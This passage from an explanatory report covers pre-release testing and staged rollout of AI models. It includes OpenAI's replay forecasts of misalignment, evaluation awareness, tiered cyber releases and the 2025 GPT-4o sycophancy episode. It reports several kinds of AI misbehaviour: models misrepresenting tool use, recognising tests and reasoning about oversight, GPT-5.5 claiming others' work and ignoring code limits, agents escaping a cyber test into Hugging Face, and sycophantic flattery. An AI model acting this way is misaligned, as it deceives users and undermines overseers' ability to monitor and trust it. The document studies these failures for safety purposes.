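In the last three rows, the rate was forecast to fall but rose. On the registered score, the simulation's loss on fabricated facts roughly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

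In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a web search. GPT-5.4 was forecast to almost stop doing this, but its actual rate was 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a replay can reveal something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they later simulated that release, their automated audit detected it. They call this limited evidence because they already knew about the fault and it was fairly common. A developer using the method could have found calculator hacking before releasing GPT-5.1 and still have been badly wrong about it two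 releases later.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own live use, a run labeled 5.4 → 5.4. This run has the same model and conversations as real use, so any remaining error must come from the simulated environment. Comparing it with 5.4 → 5.2 isolates the effect of using conversations from an older model's users.

Imperfect reproduction of the live environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect reproduction, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers mainly blame their use of different software from the live product's to generate replies, which they say they have since fixed. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the imitated scaffolding S caused more error than the borrowed context C. This is fairly good news, because engineers can improve the imitation but can't get next month's conversations in advance.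 But the test covered only four releases of one model family, which gave C little chance to cause errors, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Errors from S and C can also partly cancel, so some of the good forecasts may be partly due to luck.

Rates also drift while a model is in use. They typically varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers now think that using only the latest conversations would have given better forecasts.

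The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also late. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to match them. But the published forecasts are not the ones OpenAI had when it decided to release the model.

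The change made the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts statistically significant, with p falling from 0.13 using the March forecasts to 0.006 using the April ones. The team then found a mistake in its figures for the challenging prompts, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. Because they made that correction after seeing the outcomes, they caution against treating the final figure as confirmation.

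For harassment, the later forecast was less accurate. The system card's launch estimate was about 47 violations per 100,000 replies, the April forecast was 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4. This comparison assumes the same graders. OpenAI had expected fewer violations in live use than in its launch estimate, because the estimate left out the product's other safeguards.

At that launch, OpenAI used the estimates mainly to check for serious deterioration, and said it would investigate further if it found any. This is a sensible use for a method with such errors, but it is a weaker commitment than setting a fixed rate above which OpenAI would hold a model back. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

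### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because a single task can involve hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files and websites. If the unreleased agent acted on live systems, the rehearsal could cause the harm it is meant to predict, as happened in the AI Security Institute's test. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. The second model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

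They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. A judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated one for real in 11.6% of cases. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give, though a better judge might still tell them apart.

OpenAI used the same approach to assess GPT-5.5 before release. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all the faults were minor. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. These details are useful to the people who must supervise such an agent, and were available before most of them had used the model.

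### Whether the model can tell

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model classify whole conversations as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the conversations from ordinary tests as tests. By OpenAI's figures, it did the same for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the ordinary tests were recognizable from exam-style questions or requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

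The researchers also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In alignment tests, 1.2 to 26.8% of samples included a statement by GPT-5.2 that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight in general, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 0.84 to 76% of samples from ordinary tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

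These differences are large, but they come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own users' conversations. In a replay, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote all the previous replies, and a more perceptive model might notice this.

By September 2026, the newsletter Transformer had reported that Apollo, an outside group that tests models for deception, did not consider GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests. OpenAI reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A replay is a reasonable response to Apollo's problem, but GPT-5.2's low awareness of being tested may not carry over to Astra. Transformer also describes Astra's chain of thought as much harder to monitor. In the 2026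 study, the graders relied on models' chains of thought to spot several kinds of misalignment. If the monitor for Astra did too, it could have raised fewer flags partly because it could no longer interpret the model's reasoning.

### What one reply leaves out

The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't show the user's reaction, which can help reveal misbehaviour. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was growing unhappier, and then to check whether the assistant had contributed. The conversations they flagged were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

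In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data without making clear whether to delete whole rows. The assistant guessed that it should, and the user ran the code and lost all their data. A grader reading only the reply might have passed it, because the guess was plausible and the code worked. In another case, the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same question about whether to continue. Each question was harmless on its own, but the user objected to the repetition. In a replay, the new model would have written only one of those eight messages.

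A replay can also miss a new model's habit of flattering people a little in every reply, because the older model wrote the earlier part of each conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That result isn't conclusive, because the user's side has to be simulated too, and the simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial were poor guides to what real people would do. Replays are even less able to show effects that build up over many weeks.

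The replays forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, a category that covers replies that encourage dependence or exclusivity, or that manipulate the user. The real rate rose about two and a half times, so a developer relying on the forecast would have had no warning. That should worry anyone who hopes to use replays to predict such harms. But the miss doesn't prove that replays are unsuited to the problem, because the cause may have been the same software mismatch that spoiled other forecasts.

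A replay can also represent only the people in the recordings. OpenAI used conversations only from users whose settings let it use their data to improve its models, after automatically removing account details and other identifying information. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, its own employees' chats, and products that others build on its models, as well as conversations with attached files, which it excluded for technical reasons. The main forecasts therefore give little evidence about a clinic that has built a tool like Penda's, or about someone who uploads a contract and asks what it means.

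Most of these exclusions protect people's privacy, and it would be wrong to drop them to get a better sample. But people may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and mistakes in those conversations could do unusual harm. Removing personal details can also distort the results. OpenAI suspected that this had made GPT-5.5 appear to fabricate facts in some replies when it hadn't.

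The recorded conversations also leave out people who have never used the older model and people the system affects who never use it. If a new model can do something that leads people to ask new kinds of questions, the old prefixes won't include those questions.

The method will usually miss very rare faults as well. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even the audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 could rule out new kinds of misalignment only down to a rate of about 3 in 100,000, assuming it would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. Because of these limits, the method can't replace red teaming, and OpenAI presents it as an addition.

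### Audits with public conversations

Outsiders who want to check a developer's forecasts can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, since they don't have the developer's private ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats anonymously.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent conversations. The replay also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These predictions are crude, but better than one might expect from chats two or three years old.

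The method is much weaker for work with tools. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations it used had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

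Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models through invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether everyday chats carry some information about dangerous tendencies or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case the agreement shows little about danger. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

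An outside auditor can run this kind of replay on any model it can access, though access before release has to come from the developer. To check the forecast afterwards, the auditor also needs the rates from live conversations, which only the developer has.

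## Opening access in stages

However good the rehearsal, somebody has to be the first to rely on the new model. A staged release keeps that first group small.

### What a developer can hold back

A developer can limit access to a new model in four ways. It can admit employees first, then invited organisations, then paying customers, then everyone. It can let everyone chat with the model but switch off its memory, its web browser or its help with hacking. It can send 1% of conversations to the new model and the rest to the old one. It can keep the weights on its own computers instead of publishing them for anyone to download.

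These limits work independently. A company can give the public a model with its riskiest functions turned off while giving a few specialists the full version. Customers can also add their own limits. OpenAI, for example, lets organisations restrict GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, to approved websites and desktop applications and control what it uploads and downloads.

Publishing the weights is different because nobody can undo it. A company can close an account or switch off a function within minutes, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so any condition for withdrawing the model becomes useless. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that the risks of published weights spread irreversibly across borders, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the developer gives up control of both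 the scaffolding (S) and the context (C).

### Who the early users are

In a shadow run, users keep talking to the old model while the new model answers the same messages out of sight. This resembles a deployment simulation, but it uses current messages and can run in the live software, so it should avoid the software mismatch that spoiled several of OpenAI's forecasts. It can't show how people react to the new replies. It is also awkward for agents, because any emails the new model sent would duplicate the old model's.

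A developer that wants to see how users react to a new model can give it to a small random share of them. Those users resemble current users as a whole, so the developer can fairly compare them with everyone else. Random selection is the best way to find common faults and measure their effects. But most of the selected users haven't volunteered, and a small sample contains very few people from any minority. Random selection doesn't keep attackers out either, because someone who opens a hundred accounts can expect one of them to be in a 1% sample.

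Vetted testers suit functions too dangerous to give to strangers. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work uses identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Google's equivalent, Fairwind, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access, as Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports. These testers can search hard for serious faults. But people who have signed agreements and know they are monitored won't behave like anonymous criminals, and security engineers won't misread an answer the way a beginner would.

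Opt-in previews attract enthusiasts. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* describes Google recruiting "power users" who enjoy new technology and like giving feedback. They probably write more useful bug reports than most people, and they can work around faults. Their experience is a poor guide to what will happen when a bank or an employer gives the same assistant to someone who never wanted it.

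A developer can combine these methods. For example, it could test a medical chatbot in a shadow run to catch gross errors, then release it to clinicians who check its answers, and only then to a random 1% of patients.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI made the term "staged release" familiar in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company left time between releases to study risks and benefits as the models got larger. OpenAI published the weights of a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

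Selected partners studied the model during those months. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, they had confirmed that its output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

In its August report, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the largest one. This was an early but loose condition for withholding a model. OpenAI had little chance of noticing misuse, because people ran the downloaded model on their own machines. Each stage also tested a different model, so good behaviour by a small version was limited evidence about one twice the size.

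By November, other groups had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The example was useful, but holding back the largest GPT-2 can hardly have protected anyone by then.

The following year, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and gave access only through its API, at first to a small private group. This let it reverse a stage that went badly, which it could not have done with GPT-2. Staged release now usually means limiting either the number of people who can use the full model or the functions available to a wider group.

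### Three releases in 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore split the release. The general version refuses advanced hacking work. Access for such work would go first to a small group of testers, then to approved defenders in a tier called Daybreak Blue.

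Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the United States government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to widen this access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has met such a condition.

The general release moved much faster. Selected organisations got Astra on 3 September. 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* records that Business and Pro customers had it a day later, and those on the $20 Plus plan a few hours after that. A day is long enough to discover overloaded servers or a very common fault in the model, but many complaints take longer to arrive. OpenAI had promised general access "in the coming days" on the day of the launch, before the first users could have reported much. Fortune (2026) adds that the limited start gave the company time to expand its computing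 capacity, so safety was only part of the reason for it.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work at first and planned to relax them later. This is the right order because customers will complain when safeguards are too strict, but attackers who get through won't report that they are too loose.

Who gets access also matters because the safeguards sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests with known tricks for getting past safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success with each try and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. In practice, repeated tries are unlikely to be independent, and the attacker also has to get past separate filters and avoid losing the account. But a developer that opens a model to millions of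 strangers has to plan for people who keep trying.

Two months after the launch, OpenAI still reserved its most specialised cyber model for vetted users. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company introduced a model on 5 November for finding exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set, and invited security teams to apply through Daybreak. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) identifies the model as an Astra model.

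The choice of tier can make a large difference. Business Standard reports that in an internal OpenAI test of the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests with its standard safeguards and only slightly more, 2%, through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the stricter Daybreak Red tier, completed 95%.

Anthropic also gives some specialists broader access than the public. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to very few users in April 2026, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

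Anthropic kept this arrangement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was open only to certain American organisations at its release.

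This is a set of permanent tiers as much as a staged release. Anthropic may never intend to give the public everything that Mythos users have, which would be sensible for some functions. But Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ in S and C, so a summer with few problems among infrastructure engineers doesn't show how well the safeguards on Fable 5.1 will hold up against the public.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to Fairwind's cyber defenders, in a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. Google was still adjusting those restrictions with feedback from early testers, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). It had not then given a date for the public release, so it could wait for the testers' results, whereas OpenAI had already promised access within days.

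The wait was short, though. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people on Google's free plan still could not use it. Google also planned to admit hundreds of new collaborators to Fairwind, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

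All three companies gave cyber defenders their strongest hacking tools first, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had the same help. That is a good reason to start with defenders, but Google could learn little from them about how a lawyer or a student would use Argon. After the defenders, the order at OpenAI and Google depended largely on who paid. Paying more for a chatbot doesn't make someone better at spotting its mistakes or more typical of later users.

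### How long a stage has to last

Suppose a chatbot causes a certain harm once in 50,000 conversations, and the developer's monitoring catches 60% of cases. It then detects about one case in every 83,000 conversations. By the 3/p rule, the developer needs about 250,000 conversations for a 95% chance of detecting at least one case. It should expect five real cases in those conversations, and to catch three of them.

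If the product has 10 million conversations a day and the new model handles 1% of them, the stage reaches 250,000 conversations in two and a half days. With v for daily conversations, s for the share that goes to the new model, p for the rate of harm and d for the fraction that monitoring catches, the number of days is

3 / (v × s × p × d)

which here is 3 / (10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00002 × 0.6), or 2.5.

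This is only the time it takes for the harm to happen. If a report then takes another four days to reach someone who can shut the new model off, the model would cause eight more cases at 1% of traffic, compared with 800 at full traffic. Limiting traffic reduces the harm done during a slow response, though it doesn't make the model itself safer.

The developer loses most of that benefit if it widens access too soon. If it goes to full traffic after two and a half days, a report of a case from the end of the first day won't arrive until the end of the fifth. By then the model will have run at full traffic for two and a half days and caused about 500 more cases. The stage should therefore last at least six and a half days, two and a half to collect the conversations and four for the reports to arrive.

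Now suppose the harm affects only people who write in one minority language. They account for 0.5% of traffic, and the harm occurs in one in 50,000 of their conversations. A 1% stage includes 500 of their conversations a day, so reaching 250,000 would take 500 days. Long before then, the developer would have seen millions of harmless conversations with other people and might have concluded that the model was safe.

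The developer has to recruit this group directly. Its members have 50,000 conversations a day across the whole product. If half of those went to the new model, the stage would take ten days and use only 0.25% of all traffic. But the five expected cases of harm would all occur in a group that is easy to neglect, so its members should know about the trial and be able to refuse. If five cases would be intolerable, the developer shouldn't use people to look for the harm.

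Developers can detect the risk of rare harms sooner by watching for warning signs. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 1,000, and one in 50 of these breaches does real damage. Damage then occurs once in 50,000 tasks, but the developer needs only about 5,000 tasks to detect a breach, even if monitoring misses 40% of them. Those 5,000 tasks would cause an average of 0.1 cases of real damage. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering such signals as well as results when deciding whether to release an agent, including how often it breaks its constraints and how complete a record it leaves of its actions. This works only for harms that have a recognisable warning sign.

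The 60% figure needs checking too. A developer can plant invented bad conversations among real ones and count how many the monitor flags, though invented cases may be easier to spot. If the monitor catches only 30%, the stage has to be twice as long.

### Writing the conditions first

Before anyone gets access, the developer should write down what it will count, how many conversations it needs and who has authority to decide. If it chooses its standard after seeing the results, it will find it easy to call them good enough. For the imaginary chatbot, with a limit of one case in 50,000 conversations, the conditions could look like this.

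| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Widen | No detected case in 250,000 conversations, after waiting four more days for late reports |
| Hold at 1% | One detected case. Continue to 395,000 conversations and wait four days, then widen if there is no second case |
| Withdraw | Two detected cases at any time, or one that caused a death |
| Hold whatever the count | The reporting system failed, or nobody with authority has reviewed the results |

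The figure of 395,000 comes from the same reasoning as 3/p. With one detected case, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit if a rate at the limit would have produced an average of at least 4.74 detections. Reaching that average takes 4.74 × 50,000 / 0.6, or about 395,000.

Under these conditions, a model exactly at the limit would pass about 8% of the time, and a model ten times safer would pass about 93% of the time. If the developer widened access only after a first run with no errors, those rates would fall to 5% and about 74%. Whether it matters more to block unsafe models or to pass safer ones depends on the harm. For a wrong tax deadline, most people would accept the more lenient rule.

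The conditions should also cover particular groups. A developer could require 250,000 conversations from the people it recruited and another 250,000 from everyone else. It should restart the count after any substantial change, such as switching on memory.

A count of conversations is the wrong measure for some harms. Bengio and colleagues in Singapore want real-world trials of mental-health effects with a "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". If a chatbot harms people only after two months of daily use, a stage that lasts a week will miss the harm however many people take part. For harms like this, the condition has to specify how long each person uses the system.

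The 2026 releases fall well short of this. "The right calibration" doesn't specify how many blocked requests or successful attacks OpenAI would accept. A company may have good reason to keep some cyber thresholds secret, since attackers could learn from them. But it can still show them to a regulator or an outside auditor before the stage begins, so that someone else can tell if it moves them later.

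### Employees as the first users

Employees have often used a model for weeks before outsiders get it. When Google announced Argon, its agents had already changed how memory worked across the company's data centres and were rewriting parts of its software, according to Help Net Security. This internal use is deployment too, although many discussions of staged release start with the first customer.

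METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that using a model internally can carry unacceptable risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is concerned about employees misusing a model, the model pursuing its own aims, and thieves stealing its weights. It therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier. A slow public release does not address these dangers while the model is already in use inside the company.

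Waiting may even do harm if employees can use a model throughout the delay to build its successor, because the public falls further behind what the company has and outsiders have less chance to notice problems. For this reason, *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post its writer calls unpolished and open to revision, argues against delaying public release unless the developer also delays further development and internal use. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public for months. Delay still protects the public from misuse by strangers and gives defenders time to repair software, which are substantial benefits for a model like Mythos. The post's argument is more persuasive for models whose main danger is what the company itself does with them.

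OpenAI slowed its internal work in 2026 after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It kept certain larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. This was effectively a staged release, because the company expanded the model's activity only after meeting a condition.

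A regulator could go further and require a fixed waiting period before employees use any new model for their work. This would give outside testers a chance to find a serious fault before the company came to depend on the model. Existing rules of thumb for testing suggest a period of about four weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most severe risks and testing methods. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and actively worked on it for three.

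A fixed period is easy to enforce and hard for an impatient manager to shorten. But its start would be hard to define, because developers train models continuously and test unfinished versions, and an agent may use real tools during training, before anyone calls it a product. A company could also wait out the period without learning anything. A better rule would require both a minimum period and specific work within it, such as giving outside testers full access and responding to their findings in writing.

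The number of days is an even worse measure once real users are involved. Four weeks at 1% of the imaginary chatbot's traffic would yield 2.8 million conversations, enough to detect a harm that occurs once in 560,000. A clinic's chatbot with 1,000 conversations a day would yield 28,000 in the same time, even at full traffic, enough to reliably detect only harms that occur at least once in about 5,600. The clinic would have to wait far longer for equally good evidence, or get it some other way.

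### Whether the delay is worth it

A gradual release may not prevent much misuse if the new model is hardly more capable than the last one. It may also be unnecessary if the developer has measured the model's dangerous abilities with a wide margin for error, made its safeguards hard to defeat, and closely monitored its use.

These doubts are reasonable for minor updates but less convincing for a model like Astra, which OpenAI itself says is far better at hacking than its predecessor. They also assume that the other safeguards work, and the company had just learned from Hugging Face that its agents could get out of a test. A limited start is most valuable when a developer might be wrong about its other precautions. The doubts also concern only deliberate misuse. Patients who leave out a crucial symptom will do so even if the new model is barely better than the old one, and the developer may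 have to watch some of them use it to discover the problem.

Competition is a more practical obstacle. Astra's staggered release frustrated users, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI had already planned to widen access within days, so the complaints may not have changed anything. The company also has money at stake in the restricted functions. Fortune reports that it regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue.

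A rival's release can also remove the reason for waiting, as happened with GPT-2. If another company already offers the same dangerous ability to everyone, holding it back protects few people. But this applies only to that ability, and is no reason to skip a stage that would show how people misunderstand a product, because a competitor's users are using a different system.

A company that waits six and a half days while its rivals wait one will probably lose some customers. Regulators could reduce that loss by requiring every developer to write down its conditions and show them to an outsider before a release. Each company could still choose a stage that suits its product, but would have to explain why if it cut that stage short.

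## Collecting feedback from users and training on it

Even a long enough trial can mislead a developer who measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT's default model on a small number of users, who liked it. Within two days of the full release, it was clear that the model flattered people far too much. A longer trial would have made little difference, because the flattery was already very common and the trial had counted it as a success.

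Developers use feedback from users to find faults in a model and to train the next version. Training on a thumbs-up is riskier than using it to look for faults, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the thumbs-up, whether that was a correct answer or a compliment to the user.

### Whom each kind of feedback reaches

| Source | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | What it can't measure |
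|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies | Users who bother to rate | Users who never rate | Whether the answer was true, or still seemed good a week later |
| Complaints | Users who notice a fault and report it | People who believed a wrong answer, or gave up | How common the fault is |
| Behaviour, such as returning the next day | Nearly all users | People who have already left | Why someone came back |
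| A/B tests | A random share of current users | Most members of small groups, and future users | Anything outside the chosen measures, or after the test ends |
| Expert testers | A few trained people | Ordinary users | How often a fault occurs in real use |
| Automated analysis of conversations | Users whose chats the developer may analyse | Users who opt out | What people did after the conversation |

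None of these sources reliably reaches people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as the patients whose needs the American care model underestimated.

User complaints are useful for testing new models. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. By OpenAI's count, the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. But this test leaves out conversations in which nobody caught the error. For example, a person who asks about a drug because they know nothing about it is unlikely to flag a wrong dose.

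Praise from users can also be a warning sign. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that one of the first signs of trouble was a series of emails that delighted ChatGPT users sent to the company's leaders in March 2025. They wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. A system that sorted feedback into satisfied and dissatisfied users would have counted these emails as positive.

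Users' behaviour is even harder to interpret. Someone may send ten more messages because the chatbot is helpful or because it keeps misunderstanding them. An A/B test doesn't resolve this, and it shows only how two versions differ. If both versions flatter people equally, the test won't reveal it.

Reading the conversations would answer some of these questions, but no staff could read hundreds of millions of chats, and few users would want them to. One alternative is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries together. Analysts see descriptions of the groups, which can reveal uses of the chatbot that nobody had thought to look for. Clio hides groups so small that they might identify someone, but a rare harm may appear only in those groups, so analysts could miss it.

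Other ways of analysing conversations find only what the developer searches for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Engineers combined several changes that had each looked good individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. They also added a reward signal (a score used in training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

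Users' preferences had already shaped GPT-4o in other ways. The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. This training did much to make GPT-4o popular, but early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

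For the April update, OpenAI made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH seemed slightly off. OpenAI writes that this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH validated users too readily and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy.

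OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and good results from everything else, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company accepted that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions (S in the formula B = f(M, S, C)) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version of the model (M), and it finished on Tuesday, about 24 hours later. It published its full account on Friday 2 May.

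The earlier version, from late March, had the same fault. Sam Altman had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The A/B test probably compared HH with this version, in which case both models were sycophantic.

OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements of how much each change contributed.

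Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. The testers were right this time, but one case can't show that their hunches are generally more reliable, and OpenAI doesn't say how often their doubts about earlier updates proved unfounded. OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's own published rules included an instruction to its models not to be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

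### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to give volunteers an early "alpha" version in some cases, to announce even subtle updates, and to explain their known limitations. In a shorter, earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised there to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of default personalities.

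Outsiders can check some of the results. GPT-5, the default model OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and resisted delusional ideas more. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. By November, users could choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". In its rehearsals on recorded conversations, OpenAI also began to measure replies that encourage emotional reliance, though its forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong.

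The promise to block launches matters most and is the hardest to check, because outsiders rarely learn which models a company decided not to release, or what its testers thought of the ones it released.

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may help less than it seems to. It would remove the advantage of a compliment that pleases someone for a minute and annoys them by the end of the week, but a person can be satisfied with a flatterer for months.

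### How approval turns into flattery

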